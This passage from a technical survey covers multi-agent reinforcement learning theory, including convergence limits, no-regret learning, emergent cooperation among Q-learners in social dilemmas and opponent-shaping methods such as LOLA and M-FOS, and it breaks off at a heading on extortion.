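Hart and Mas-Colell (2003) proved in *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium* that no learning rule in a large class can reach a Nash equilibrium in every game. They call these rules *uncoupled*, meaning that each agent's adjustment depends on its own payoffs and everyone's current behaviour, but not on the other agents' payoffs. Independent learning is uncoupled, and so is MADDPG, since each critic learns only from its own agent's rewards.

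One of their proofs uses three agents with two actions each. Each agent earns 1 if its action differs from that of the next agent, and the third agent's "next" is the first. The only equilibrium is for all three to choose with even odds. The argument then runs as follows:

1. Change only agent 3's payoffs, and only slightly, so that in the new equilibrium agent 1 chooses its first action 51% of the time and the others stay at 50%.
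2. A rule that always finds the equilibrium must leave all three agents at rest at this point of the new game.
3. Agent 1 has the same payoffs in both games. Under an uncoupled rule it must therefore be at rest at this point of the original game too.
4. So in the original game nothing pulls agent 1 back from 51% to 50% while the others are at 50%. By the same reasoning, nothing pulls the other two back either.
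5. For the equilibrium to be stable, these three pulls would have to add up to a net force towards it. They add up to zero, so some small disturbances grow.

The theorem covers smooth, deterministic rules in continuous time that depend only on the present state. But Hart and Mas-Colell's *Stochastic Uncoupled Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium* (2006) shows that if a game has an equilibrium in which nobody randomises, agents that experiment at random and remember the last two rounds are certain to reach one. The result doesn't limit how long this takes.

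Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2022), in *Nash, Conley, and Computation*, dropped the uncoupled condition, so their theorem covers learning rules that use everyone's payoffs. It concerns a variant of rock-paper-scissors whose equilibria form a closed loop in the space of strategies. Because that space has no hole, no continuous rule can lead play to the loop from every starting point, much as a drumskin cannot shrink onto its rim without tearing. For a whole family of similar games, the same is true of approximate equilibria, in which an agent could gain up to about 0.09 by switching strategies when payoffs run from 0 to 1.

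This theorem, too, excludes randomness and memory. Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026), in *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria*, add that the theorem relies on a strict definition of convergence and on a degenerate game, one with numerical coincidences that almost no game has. Outside such games, a trivial rule that chooses one equilibrium and moves everyone straight towards it works, but somebody must find the equilibrium first.

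Finding a Nash equilibrium is hard even with two players. The problem is complete for a complexity class called PPAD, so a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem in the class. Researchers widely believe that no such method exists. This also limits learning, because if quick, simple updates led to an equilibrium in a reasonable number of steps in every game, anyone could compute equilibria fast by simulating the learners.

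Biggar and colleagues make the stronger conjecture that no rule with quickly computable steps always converges, even if allowed exponentially many steps, unless PPAD problems can be solved quickly. They prove this for the straight-line rule. Its direction at any point defines a line through an equilibrium, and they give a fast method for finding equilibria on a given line. They leave the general conjecture open, but give evidence that proofs treating the rule as a black box will not settle it.

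These theorems show that bad cases exist, but not how common they are. Mazumdar, Ratliff and colleagues (2019), in *Policy-Gradient Algorithms Have No Guarantees of Convergence in Linear Quadratic Games*, looked for them in one of the simplest settings with continuous actions, where several controllers act on the same linear system and each has its own quadratic costs. They prove that policy gradient can come to rest only at a Nash equilibrium in such games. But when they sampled 1,000 random systems for each of various cost settings, the equilibrium was a saddle point in up to 25% of cases. A saddle point attracts from some directions and repels in others, so agents that start at a random point nearby will almost surely not converge to it, however small their steps.

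In the two such games that the team simulated, the agents ended in stable cycles whose average was not an equilibrium. The average in the xy game was an equilibrium because of a cancellation that requires updates proportional to x and y, and the updates in these two games did not have that form. The 25% figure depends on how the team sampled the games, so it is not an estimate for real control problems.

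In the zero-sum version of these games, *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient for Sequential Zero-Sum Linear Quadratic Dynamic Games* (2019) proves that suitable updates avoid this failure and reach the equilibrium if one agent leads and the other follows.

### Games in which learning settles

The clearest case in which agents do settle down is the *potential game*. In such a game, whenever one agent changes its action, the change in its payoff equals the change in a single function Φ of the joint action. If agents take turns making moves that improve their own payoffs, Φ rises each time. With finitely many actions, these moves must eventually end, leaving the agents at a Nash equilibrium.

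Both of the small games from the first section are potential games. In the prisoner's dilemma, Φ can be 0 when both agents cooperate, 2 when one defects and 3 when both defect. In the stag hunt, it can be 1 when both hunt stag, 3 when both hunt hare and 0 otherwise. Learning settles in both games, but Φ is highest at mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma and at the worse equilibrium, where both hunt hare, in the stag hunt. Φ measures incentives to switch, so it need not be highest where social welfare is highest.

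Even in a potential game, agents can fail to settle if they learn too fast. Bielawski, Chotibut and colleagues (2025), in *Heterogeneity, reinforcement learning, and chaos in population games*, studied a very large population choosing between two options, each of which becomes more costly as more agents use it. If everyone learns at the same rate a, their update for the share x that uses the first option is equivalent to

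ln(x′ / (1 − x′)) = ln(x / (1 − x)) − a(x − b),

where b is the equilibrium share. Near equilibrium, each step multiplies the deviation by 1 − ab(1 − b). With b at 0.6, small deviations die out if a is below about 8.3 and grow if it is higher. The paper proves that fast enough learning leads to chaos whenever the two options have different costs, including in populations whose members learn at different rates.

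The average share still converges to b, by the same cancellation as in the xy game, but the average cost does not fall to its equilibrium level. Suppose the first option costs each user 0.4x, the second costs 0.6(1 − x), and the share x alternates between 0.3 and 0.9. The average share is 0.6, the equilibrium value, so checking only average use would not reveal that the total cost is 0.33 in every round, against 0.24 at equilibrium.

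Slower learning fixes this problem, but an agent whose partners keep changing has reason not to learn too slowly. In harmonic games, learning slowly is not enough, because plain gradient learners drift outwards at any constant step size. Lazarsfeld and colleagues note that every finite game is the sum of a potential part and a harmonic part. Mixed-motive games generally contain both, and neither guarantee carries over to the combination.

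### No-regret learning and coarse correlated equilibria

Learners can reach a weaker goal in every finite game. An agent's *regret* is how much more it would have earned by playing the best single action in every round, with the other agents' actions held fixed. In a no-regret method, average regret falls to zero or below over time, whatever the other agents do. The multiplicative weights method, which shifts probability towards actions that have done well, is a no-regret method if its learning rate shrinks over time.

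If all agents learn this way, the long-run record of joint play approaches the set of *coarse correlated equilibria*. These are probability distributions over joint actions in which no agent could gain by committing in advance to one fixed action:

E[rᵢ(a)] ≥ E[rᵢ(a′ᵢ, a₋ᵢ)] for every agent i and every action a′ᵢ,

where E is the average over joint actions a drawn from the distribution. The inequality states that nobody has positive average regret, which is why no-regret learning leads there.

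Suppose two agents playing rock-paper-scissors always make the same move, with rock, paper and scissors each a third of the time. Every round is a tie, so both earn 0. An agent that switched to playing any single move every round would also average 0, because the other would still play each move equally often. This pattern of play is therefore a coarse correlated equilibrium, but it is not a Nash equilibrium because the agents' moves are not independent.

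A *correlated equilibrium* is stricter, because no agent can gain by deviating even after it learns its own part of the joint action. The tying pair doesn't qualify, since an agent told to play rock knows that the other will too, and would switch to paper. A traffic light can produce a correlated equilibrium. Suppose that a car at a crossing earns 1 for driving through alone and 0 for waiting, and that both cars lose 10 if they collide. With a light, drivers do best to go on green and wait on red, and if it lets each car through half the time, each averages 0.5. In the symmetric Nash equilibrium without a light, each car drives with probability 1/11 and averages 0.

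Hart and Mas-Colell point out that uncoupled rules can reach correlated equilibria, although they cannot guarantee Nash equilibria. In their view, coordination has to come from either the type of equilibrium or the learning rule. Learners have no outside signal, such as a traffic light, to coordinate their actions, but they can use their shared history instead.

The guarantee is more informative in some games than in others. In two-player zero-sum games, each agent's average play approaches a Nash equilibrium. In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting would have earned an agent at least 1 more in every round in which it cooperated, so the share of rounds in which no-regret learners cooperate must shrink towards zero. In other games, many very different outcomes satisfy the guarantee. The guarantee also applies to all rounds taken together, and Milionis and colleagues list proofs that averages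 can converge while play itself diverges, repeats or is chaotic.

### More agents and more exploration

Early results for large groups were discouraging. In *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players* (2018), Sanders, Farmer and Galla studied learning in games with random payoffs and many actions per agent. They found that the range of settings in which learning reaches a stable point shrinks to nothing as the number of players grows. However, every agent's payoff in these games depends on every other agent.

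Leonte, Hussain and colleagues (2025), in *Convergence and Connectivity*, studied Q-learners that interact only with their neighbours in a network. Each agent chooses action i with probability proportional to exp(Qᵢ/T), where T is its exploration rate. If two actions have values of 4 and 3, the better one is 2.7 times as likely at T = 1 and about 22,000 times as likely at T = 0.1. When every linked pair plays the same two-player game, the continuous-time version of this learning converges to a single outcome from any starting point if every agent has

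T > δρ.

δ measures how far linked agents' payoffs are from cancelling out, and ρ measures how connected the network is. If every linked pair plays a zero-sum game, δ is 0 and any exploration is enough. In random networks, ρ is roughly the average number of neighbours, plus terms that depend on chance variation and grow slowly with the number of agents. The number of neighbours therefore matters much more than the size of the group.

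Simulations with up to 200 agents fit this. In a network version of Sato and colleagues' game, δ is 0.2, so agents with about ten neighbours should need an exploration rate T of around 2 to converge. When each pair of agents was linked with probability 0.05, Q-learning converged at exploration rates below 2 with more than 150 agents. When the probability was 0.75, it could fail to converge with as few as 25. The team suggests that designers could apply this by, for example, limiting the communication range of robots in a swarm. The theorem covers repeated play of a fixed payoff table and has not been extended to Markov games.

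Large groups can make convergence easier for other kinds of learner. *Game Connectivity and Adaptive Dynamics* (2023) considers games in which no agent is ever indifferent between two actions. Some of these games have an equilibrium in which no agent randomises. When there are enough players relative to the number of actions, a simple learning rule reaches such an equilibrium in all but an exponentially small fraction of those games. So the instability that Sanders and colleagues found depends on the learning rule as well as the number of players.

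### Stable but bad outcomes

Exploration has a price: agents that explore more settle further from a Nash equilibrium, because they keep choosing actions they know to be worse. It also affects which outcome they reach. In the stag hunt, suppose both agents explore at rate T and each hunts stag with probability p. They are at rest when

p = 1 / (1 + exp((3 − 4p)/T)).

At T = 0.1, one stable solution has p close to 1 and another has p close to 0, so the result depends on where the agents start. At T = 1, the only solution has p at about 6%. The added exploration makes the outcome predictable but removes the better solution. Each hunter averages about 2.8, when both could have had 4.

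Competitive training can stall in a similar way. In *Stackelberg Games for Learning Emergent Behaviors During Competitive Autocurricula*, Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2023) describe a simulated boxer that punches much harder than its opponent. It learns to win by an early knockout, so the opponent never survives long enough to learn footwork. Neither agent then has any pressure to improve, and training stops at an equilibrium between two crude policies.

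Their remedy changes MADDPG so that one agent, the leader, accounts for how the other will adjust to its update. In a simulated fencing game, this helped some attacking robots learn more complex strategies. Two of the best attackers lured the defender into arm positions that temporarily limited its movement.

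## When do self-interested learners cooperate?

A single round of the prisoner's dilemma has one equilibrium, mutual defection. Repetition adds others, because an agent can make its next action depend on what the other has just done. Suppose two agents cooperate until one of them defects and then defect for ever, a strategy called *grim trigger*. With the payoffs from the first section (T = 5, R = 3, P = 1, S = 0), an agent that keeps cooperating has a return of

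3 + 3γ + 3γ² + … = 3/(1 − γ).

An agent that defects gets 5 once and 1 in every later round, which is worth

5 + γ/(1 − γ).

Cooperating is at least as good if 3 ≥ 5(1 − γ) + γ, which gives

γ ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5.

For other payoffs the threshold is (T − R)/(T − P). If γ is the chance that the game continues after each round, a γ of 0.5 means the game lasts two rounds on average, so cooperation doesn't require a very long relationship. But the agents must not know which round is the last, because they would both defect in it whatever happened earlier. They would then have no reason to cooperate in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

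Always defecting remains an equilibrium at every γ, so the condition shows that cooperation can last once it exists, but not that learners will learn to cooperate.

### Why learners miss the cooperative equilibrium

Cooperating earns an agent more reward than defecting only if its partner already retaliates against defection. At the start of training, agents act more or less at random and none of them retaliate, so defecting earns more, as it does in a single round. Both agents therefore learn to defect before any lasting cooperation develops. Without cooperation to defend, neither learns to retaliate, and an agent that later tries cooperating alone gets less reward.

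Exploration causes a further problem, because an agent can't tell whether its partner's defection was exploratory or deliberate. Suppose both agents have learned grim trigger, but each takes the wrong action 5% of the time. Cooperation then breaks down after about ten rounds on average. If the agents remember only the last round, cooperation resumes when both cooperate by accident in the same round, which has a probability of 1 in 400. Over a long run, these agents cooperate with each other in only 2.5% of rounds.

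### Q-learners that remember one round

The simplest Q-learner that can retaliate uses the last round's two actions as its state. It has four states with two actions in each, so it can learn 16 strategies. Bertrand, Duque and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, explain that only three of these can be stable when both agents use the same one: always defect, grim trigger, and win-stay, lose-shift. Tit-for-tat, which copies the partner's last action, is not among them.

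| Last round (own action, partner's action) | Always defect | Grim trigger | Win-stay, lose-shift | Tit-for-tat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate, cooperate | Defect | Cooperate | Cooperate | Cooperate |
| Cooperate, defect | Defect | Defect | Defect | Defect |
| Defect, cooperate | Defect | Defect | Defect | Cooperate |
| Defect, defect | Defect | Defect | Cooperate | Defect |

Win-stay, lose-shift repeats its last action after a payoff of 3 or 5 and switches after 0 or 1. If one agent defects by accident, both defect in the next round and then both cooperate again. With the same 5% error rate, two such agents both cooperate in about 82% of rounds.

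The price of forgiveness is a weaker threat. A defector gains T − R at once and loses only R − P, one round later, so the strategy needs

γ > (T − R)/(R − P).

With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the right-hand side is 1, so win-stay, lose-shift is not an equilibrium, however patient the agents are. If mutual cooperation paid 4 instead of 3, the threshold would be one third.

Tit-for-tat fails for a different reason. *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analysed the donation game, a prisoner's dilemma in which cooperating costs an agent c and gives its partner b. Against a tit-for-tat partner, a patient agent does best by always cooperating and an impatient one by always defecting, so neither learns tit-for-tat itself. But when agents chose between whole strategies instead of single actions, the population moved from defection through tit-for-tat to a more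 forgiving version of it, and cooperation stayed close to 100%.

Bertrand and colleagues proved that Q-learners can get from always defecting to win-stay, lose-shift. In their proof, one table of value estimates controls both agents, and the learning has three stages:

1. Both agents defect, and the estimate for defecting after mutual defection falls towards its true value. If the initial estimate for cooperating was higher than that, both agents eventually switch to cooperating after mutual defection.
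2. They still defect after mutual cooperation, so they alternate between the two. The estimate for defecting after mutual cooperation falls until cooperating looks better.
3. Both agents now cooperate after mutual cooperation too, and they continue to do so.

With a shared table, both agents switch in the same round, so neither is exploited while the other catches up. The proof also needs suitably optimistic initial estimates, small learning steps and little exploration. In simulations, no pair learned to cooperate when each agent took its less favoured action 20% of the time.

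Meylahn and Schäfer (2026), in *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners*, removed the shared table and let the agents explore for ever. Such agents never settle on one strategy, so the question becomes how much of the time they cooperate. An agent leaves a strategy when random variation reverses the order of two value estimates, which is most likely where they are closest. If both agents always defect, the gap between the estimates is P − S, the cost of cooperating alone. If both use win-stay, lose-shift, the smallest gap is γ(R − P) − (T − R), the later loss from defecting minus the immediate gain. With very little exploration, cooperation should therefore take up more of the time than defection if

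γ > (T − R + P − S)/(R − P).

For payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, this requires a discount factor γ above 1.5, which is impossible because γ cannot exceed 1. If the payoff for mutual cooperation is 4 instead of 3, the threshold is 0.67, and it rises to about 0.85 if the agents choose at random in 10% of rounds.

Meylahn and Schäfer tested the full version of this rule on 13,680 combinations of payoffs and learning settings, running each for 200 million rounds from each of ten starting points. Grim trigger hardly ever appeared. The rule predicted well whether mutual defection would take up most of the rounds, scoring about 0.95 on a scale where always giving the same answer scores at most 0.5. It scored only 0.6 to 0.7 at predicting whether mutual cooperation would take up most of the rounds, partly because the agents also spent time taking roughly equal turns exploiting each other. With slower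 learning or less exploration, the starting point sometimes still affected the outcome after 200 million rounds, and few real agents will meet that many times.

Other work also finds that learned cooperation is fragile. *On the Emergence of Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2022) found that Q-learners cooperate under narrower conditions than those implied by stochastic stability, a standard test of which equilibria survive rare mistakes. In *How Exploration Breaks Cooperation in Shared-Policy Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), deep Q-learners on a grid shared one network, and cooperation collapsed as exploration increased. The collapse came at about the same level of exploration on grids of 30 × 30, 40 × 40 and 50 × 50.

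However, Geng and colleagues found that some randomness can help: agents escape mutual defection sooner if they update from smaller samples of experience, because their estimates then vary more. In a stag hunt with rare exploration, the agents spend more time cooperating than defecting in the long run only if R + S > T + P. The stag hunt in the first section does not meet this condition, since 4 + 0 is less than 3 + 3.

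### Cooperation without retaliation

Even Q-learners with no memory of past rounds sometimes cooperate. Banchio and Mantegazza (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, simulated such agents in a family of prisoner's dilemmas. When the benefit of cooperation was low, the agents learned to defect. Otherwise they cooperated in irregular cycles. These cycles can't be caused by retaliation, because the agents have no record of what their partner did.

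Q-learners can cooperate because each updates only the estimate for the action it takes. When one agent finds that defecting earns more, the other soon finds the same, and their estimates for defecting fall. Their estimates for cooperating still reflect the time when both cooperated, so cooperating looks better again. Geng and colleagues show that in the donation game, where cooperating gives the other player a benefit b at a cost c, this pattern can persist only if the share of random actions is below 1 − √(c/b). This limit is 55% if the benefit is five times the cost, but 11% if it is 1.25 times the cost. Defecting would earn more throughout, so a better learning algorithm would remove this kind of cooperation.

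### Dilemmas that unfold over time

Cooperating is a single action in a payoff table, but on a real fishing ground it is a long course of behaviour that an agent must first learn. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) studies this difference with two grid games. A *sequential social dilemma* is a Markov game in which some policies count as cooperation and others as defection, and the returns from playing them against each other form a social dilemma.

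In Gathering, two agents collect apples worth 1 each. Either can fire a beam, and an agent hit twice leaves the game for a while. Hitting someone earns nothing directly, but the shooter then has the apples to itself. The team varied how fast apples grew back and how long a hit agent stayed out, and trained independent deep Q-learners for 40 million steps. Agents fired more often when apples were scarce and removals were long, and had little reason to fire when apples were plentiful.

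In Wolfpack, two wolves chase a prey, and the reward for a capture is larger if both are nearby. Raising the bonus for a joint capture, or the distance that counted as nearby, led to more joint captures.

The agents' own settings also mattered, sometimes in surprising ways:

- **Patience.** A higher γ led to more defection in both games, although in the repeated prisoner's dilemma it makes cooperation easier to sustain. In Gathering, the likely reason is that firing is an investment, which costs time now and brings extra apples later.
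- **Stored experience.** A larger store of past experience led to less defection in both games. In Gathering, it seems to have helped agents dodge the beam more than it helped them aim.
- **Network size.** Larger networks led to more defection in Gathering but less in Wolfpack.

The effect of network size shows why such experiments must separate the ability to cooperate from the incentive to do so. Aiming a beam at a moving rival is harder than collecting apples, and hunting together is harder than hunting alone. A small network may therefore look peaceful in the apple game, or selfish in the hunting game, only because it lacks the skill to act otherwise. This behavior doesn't show what the agents would gain by acting differently, so Leibo and colleagues estimated the incentives separately, by pairing trained policies and recording the returns. Both games contained prisoner's dilemmas, so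 no one could have predicted from a payoff table that larger networks would have opposite effects in the two games.

Another check is to train the agents on a shared reward. If they still do badly, conflicting incentives can't be the reason. But *SocialJax* (2025), a set of test environments for social dilemmas, notes that a shared reward also makes learning harder. Each agent struggles to tell which of its actions helped, and some become "lazy" and rely on the others' work. Failure with a shared reward may therefore be due to a weak learning signal rather than a task beyond the agents' abilities.

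### Sharing a resource

*A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (Perolat, Beattie and colleagues, 2017) studied twelve independent deep Q-learners on a map where apples grew back faster when more apples remained nearby. An empty spot had a 10% chance per step of growing a new apple if more than four were close by, a 1% chance if there were one or two, and no chance if there were none, so a stripped patch stayed bare until the episode ended. Agents could also hit one another with a beam that removed the target for 25 steps.

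Training went through three phases. For about 900 episodes, apples stayed plentiful because the agents harvested clumsily, not because they held back. Then they became efficient harvesters and stripped the map about halfway through each episode. At the low point, they collected less than half as many apples as they had when acting at random.

After about 1,500 episodes, the harvest recovered to slightly above its original level because the agents had learned to shoot one another with the beam. With some agents out of the game at any given time, fewer were harvesting at once and the apples could grow back. With the beam disabled, the agents used up their apples much earlier in each episode.

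This hardly counts as cooperation. Late in training, an agent did better with a policy that used the beam, whatever the others did, but the total harvest was highest when seven of the twelve agents did not use it. When only one agent had a beam, it guarded a small territory, harvested it sustainably and collected more than the others, who generally stripped the rest of the map. Walls that made territories easier to defend led to more inequality. On a map where one region was richer than the others, the first agent to learn to keep rivals out stayed ahead for the rest of training.

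### Group size

A lone agent in Perolat and colleagues' experiments learned to harvest apples sustainably, because it bore the full future loss from taking too many. In a group, an agent keeps every apple it takes but shares the future loss with the others. If taking an apple now means the group gets L fewer apples later, each of n agents loses about L/n, so an agent gains from restraint only if L is greater than n.

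*Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of group size in a similar game, Commons Harvest, by adding agents one at a time. Each agent trained its own network with PPO. With two to four agents, all five training runs kept the apples growing. With five to seven, the agents ate all the apples and the harvest collapsed. Adding agents to the same map also increases demand for the apples and makes coordination harder, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of changing incentives.

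Nothing similar happened in Clean Up, where agents must clean a river for apples to grow. Total reward rose steadily with group size, partly because the team scaled apple growth and pollution to the number of agents. The agents also started from a policy that could already clean, so if they failed to clean, it was not simply because they had never discovered how.

The layout of the map also affects how much harm a defector can do. In *SocialJax*, a single defector on an open version of the harvest map severely harms the others by taking the last apple in patch after patch. On a closed version, it takes more than one defector to do that much harm.

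Geng and colleagues derived an exact limit on group size for a simpler game. Each of k agents can pay 1 into a pot, which the game multiplies by r and divides equally among them. The multiplier is r_A in good times and a lower r_B in bad times. Each defector adds 1/k to the chance that good times end, and recovery requires everyone to contribute. An agent that defects in good times saves 1 − r_A/k, but adds 1/k to the chance of losing r_A − r_B in the next round. Contributing in both states is therefore stable if

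k < r_A + γ(r_A − r_B),

provided that γ(r_A − r_B) is at least 1. With multipliers of 3 and 1.5 and γ at 0.9, the limit is 4.35, so a group of four can keep contributing but a group of five can't. Nobody needs to track or punish defectors here, because the decline of the resource does the punishing.

### Who meets whom, and what they know

Retaliation is less effective at deterring defection when agents rarely meet the same partner twice. In *The Role of Network Topology and Opponent Information in Shaping Cooperation*, Son, Hailes and Musolesi (2026) placed 32 deep Q-learners on networks, where each played the prisoner's dilemma with randomly chosen neighbours and saw only the partner's last action. In networks that linked each pair of agents with the same probability, most runs ended in complete mutual defection once that probability exceeded 0.2. An agent with many neighbours gains little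 from punishing any one of them, which has much the same effect as a lower γ.

Cooperation also depends on which agents are linked, not only on how many neighbours each has. In another type of network, Son and colleagues kept an average of four links per agent but rewired some links to distant agents. This shortened the paths across the network, and mutual defection became more common. They suggest that defection spreads faster when paths are short.

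Son and colleagues also let agents choose their partners, with everyone linked to everyone else. When agents saw only a candidate's past actions, cooperation became common whether they saw one action or ten. When they were also told who the candidate was, mutual cooperation fell below 30% of interactions if they saw one past action, but was above 50% if they saw five or ten. Son and colleagues explain that a defector needs to learn to exploit only one victim, while a cooperator attracts many partners and, if it relies on their identities, must learn to retaliate against each of them separately.

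Telling agents about their partners also hindered cooperation in a different experiment. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, trained agents that could draw on the whole history of a 100-round prisoner's dilemma. Half their episodes were against other learners and half against randomly chosen fixed strategies. The agents weren't told which kind of partner they faced, so they had to work it out during play, and they learned to cooperate with one another. Agents that were told their partner's type, or that trained only with another learner, ended in mutual defection. The result held for two learning algorithms. The explanation involves agents shaping one another's behaviour, which the next section covers.

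Information about past conduct helps more clearly. In one of Geng and colleagues' models, agents meet strangers and see a partner's reputation with probability q. Agents always defect against partners with a bad reputation, and cooperating with partners who have a good one is stable if γq > c/b. If the helper loses a fifth of what the recipient gains and γ is 0.8, agents need to see reputations more than a quarter of the time. The simplest rule for assigning reputations counts every defection as bad, so it also gives a bad reputation to agents that defect only to punish someone else.

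### From aligned to opposed interests

Most of these experiments reward each agent only for its own results, which is one point on a range. To see the rest of it, suppose that each agent in the repeated prisoner's dilemma learns from its own payoff plus w times its partner's. At w = 1 the agents are a team, and at w = −1 their interests are directly opposed. The condition for permanent retaliation becomes

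γ ≥ (2 − 3w)/(4 − w).

The threshold is 1 for directly opposed agents, so no amount of patience is enough to sustain cooperation. It falls to 0.5 at w = 0 and 0.33 at w = 0.25. Above w = 0.25, an agent facing a permanent defector does better to cooperate, so the threat of permanent retaliation is no longer credible. Above w = 2/3, no threat is needed, because each agent does best to cooperate whatever the other does.

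Pant and Yu trained 16 algorithms in 20 environments they designed, each with private, partly shared and fully cooperative rewards. The underlying payoffs stay the same across these reward settings, so a researcher can see whether an algorithm's ranking comes from the environment or from how far the agents' interests agree.

Willis and colleagues measure how much reward sharing a game needs for agents to cooperate. A game's *self-interest level* is the largest share of its own reward that each agent can keep, with the rest divided among the others, while cooperation is still everyone's best choice. For the prisoner's dilemma above, played once, it is 60%, which corresponds to w = 2/3. In games too complex to solve, they start with selfishly trained agents and increase the sharing in steps. In one game with seven agents, the average total reward rose from 208 when agents kept 46% of their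 own reward to 295 when they kept 33%, then jumped to 540 when they kept 29%. Keeping even less brought no further improvement.

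## Can an agent steer what the others learn?

An independent learner may adapt when other agents change, but it ignores its own influence on how they change. Researchers call such an agent a *naive learner*. In *opponent shaping*, an agent chooses its behaviour partly for its effect on what the others learn. "Opponent" here means any other agent, including a potential partner. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, two naive learners usually end up defecting against each other. Shaping can lead to cooperation instead, but it can also let one agent exploit the other.

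### Learning with opponent-learning awareness

Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, introduced the idea with an algorithm called LOLA. Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the parameters of two agents' policies, and V₁ and V₂ their expected returns. If agent 2 is a naive learner with step size η, its next update is

Δθ₂ = η ∇₂V₂(θ₁, θ₂),

where ∇₂ is the gradient with respect to θ₂. Agent 1 maximises the return it will have after that update, V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂). For a small step, this is approximately

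V₁(θ₁, θ₂) + (Δθ₂)ᵀ ∇₂V₁(θ₁, θ₂).

Differentiating with respect to θ₁ gives

∇₁V₁ + η (∇₂V₁)ᵀ ∇₁∇₂V₂ + η (∇₂V₂)ᵀ ∇₁∇₂V₁.

A naive learner would use only ∇₁V₁. The middle term shapes agent 2's learning. In it, ∇₂V₁ measures how agent 1's return depends on agent 2's policy, and ∇₁∇₂V₂ measures how agent 1's policy alters the direction in which agent 2 learns. Their product moves agent 1 towards policies that lead agent 2 to learn behaviour that benefits agent 1. The last term, which Foerster and colleagues left out, helps agent 1 benefit from the change it expects in agent 2 without influencing that change.

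A simplified prisoner's dilemma shows the effect. Agent 2 cooperates with probability q in every round. Agent 1 cooperates with probability c if agent 2 cooperated in the previous round, and with probability d if agent 2 defected. All three probabilities start at 0.5, the payoffs are 5, 3, 1 and 0, and each agent's objective is a high average payoff.

The slope of agent 1's payoff is −0.75 in both c and d, so a naive agent 1 would lower both. The slope of agent 2's payoff in q is −1.5, so agent 2 also learns to defect. But agent 2's slope rises by 3 per unit of c and falls by 4 per unit of d, and agent 1 gains 3.5 per unit of q. The shaping term is therefore 3.5 × 3η = 10.5η for c and 3.5 × (−4η) = −14η for d. If η is above about 0.07, agent 1 raises c and lowers d, which moves it towards tit-for-tat. Against full tit-for-tat (c = 1, d = 0), agent 2's slope is 3 − 2q, which is always positive,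 so agent 2 learns to cooperate.

Foerster and colleagues tested LOLA in a version of the iterated prisoner's dilemma where mutual cooperation pays −1 and mutual defection −2. Over 50 runs with exact gradients, pairs of LOLA agents averaged −1.06 and mostly played tit-for-tat, while pairs of naive learners averaged −1.98. With gradients estimated from samples, LOLA pairs averaged −1.17. An agent that assumed its partner was also using LOLA did no better than a standard LOLA agent.

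LOLA agents also played the Coin Game, in which a red and a blue agent collect coins on a grid. An agent gains 1 point for taking any coin, but if the coin is the other agent's colour, the other agent loses 2. Naive learners took coins of either colour. About 80% of the coins that LOLA agents took were their own colour, but this fell to about 60% when they had to infer each other's policies from behaviour.

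### What later methods fixed

When two LOLA agents meet, each wrongly assumes the other is naive. *COLA* (2022) calls the resulting behaviour "arrogant" because each agent expects to shape the other without adapting in turn. This may be why LOLA agents sometimes move away from a stable solution. *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games* (2018) restores the term that Foerster and colleagues left out. It also blends LOLA with a more stable method that anticipates the partner's update without trying to change it. COLA instead trains both agents' update rules to be consistent with each other.

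**Second derivatives.** The shaping term contains a second derivative, ∇₁∇₂V₂, which is very noisy when estimated from samples. *Advantage Alignment Algorithms* (2024) replaces it with *advantages*. An action's advantage is how much better it is than the agent's average in the same situation. For several agents, *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) writes the rule in a form equivalent to

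A*ᵢ(t) = Aᵢ(t) + βγ Hᵢ(t) Σ Aⱼ(t), with Hᵢ(t) = Σ γᵗ⁻ᵏ Aᵢ(k).

The first sum runs over the other agents j and the second over earlier steps k. Hᵢ measures how well agent i has done recently, and β sets the strength of shaping. Suppose cooperating has an advantage of −1 for the agent and +3 for its partner, and βγ is 0.5. If Hᵢ is 2, the adjusted advantage is −1 + 0.5 × 2 × 3 = 2, so the agent learns to cooperate. If Hᵢ is −2, the adjusted advantage is −4, so it learns to defect. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the resulting policy is close to tit-for-tat. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* uses the same rule to train language models.

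LOLA looks only one update ahead, or a few in later versions. *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022) turned shaping into an ordinary reinforcement learning problem. In its method, M-FOS, one step is a whole episode of the underlying game. The state consists of both agents' policies, the action is the shaper's policy for the next episode, and the reward is the shaper's return from that episode. The other agent learns between episodes, so its learning is part of the environment. The shaper needs no derivatives of that learning and can plan over many updates (100 in the paper's small games). *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* (2023) simplified M-FOS into a single network called SHAPER.

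**Learning from batches.** Most learners update on a batch of B games played in parallel. A single action then has only about 1/B of the influence on the next update, but that update affects all B games that follow. *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2024) showed that M-FOS therefore gives too much weight to the current episode. The paper's method, COALA-PG, credits each action with the rest of its own game's reward divided by B, plus the average reward of all B games in later episodes. It adds up these contributions across the batch instead of averaging them.

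Some of these results have been hard to reproduce. In *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to reproduce earlier methods before comparing them with their own. In the prisoner's dilemma, LOLA and M-FOS matched the published results. COALA-PG exploited naive learners as reported, but the team could not reproduce its training in a mixed group, which was how the COALA-PG paper achieved cooperation. Advantage Alignment failed in all six runs. No code had been released for either of the experiments that failed, so differences in the reconstruction may explain the failures.

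### Extortion

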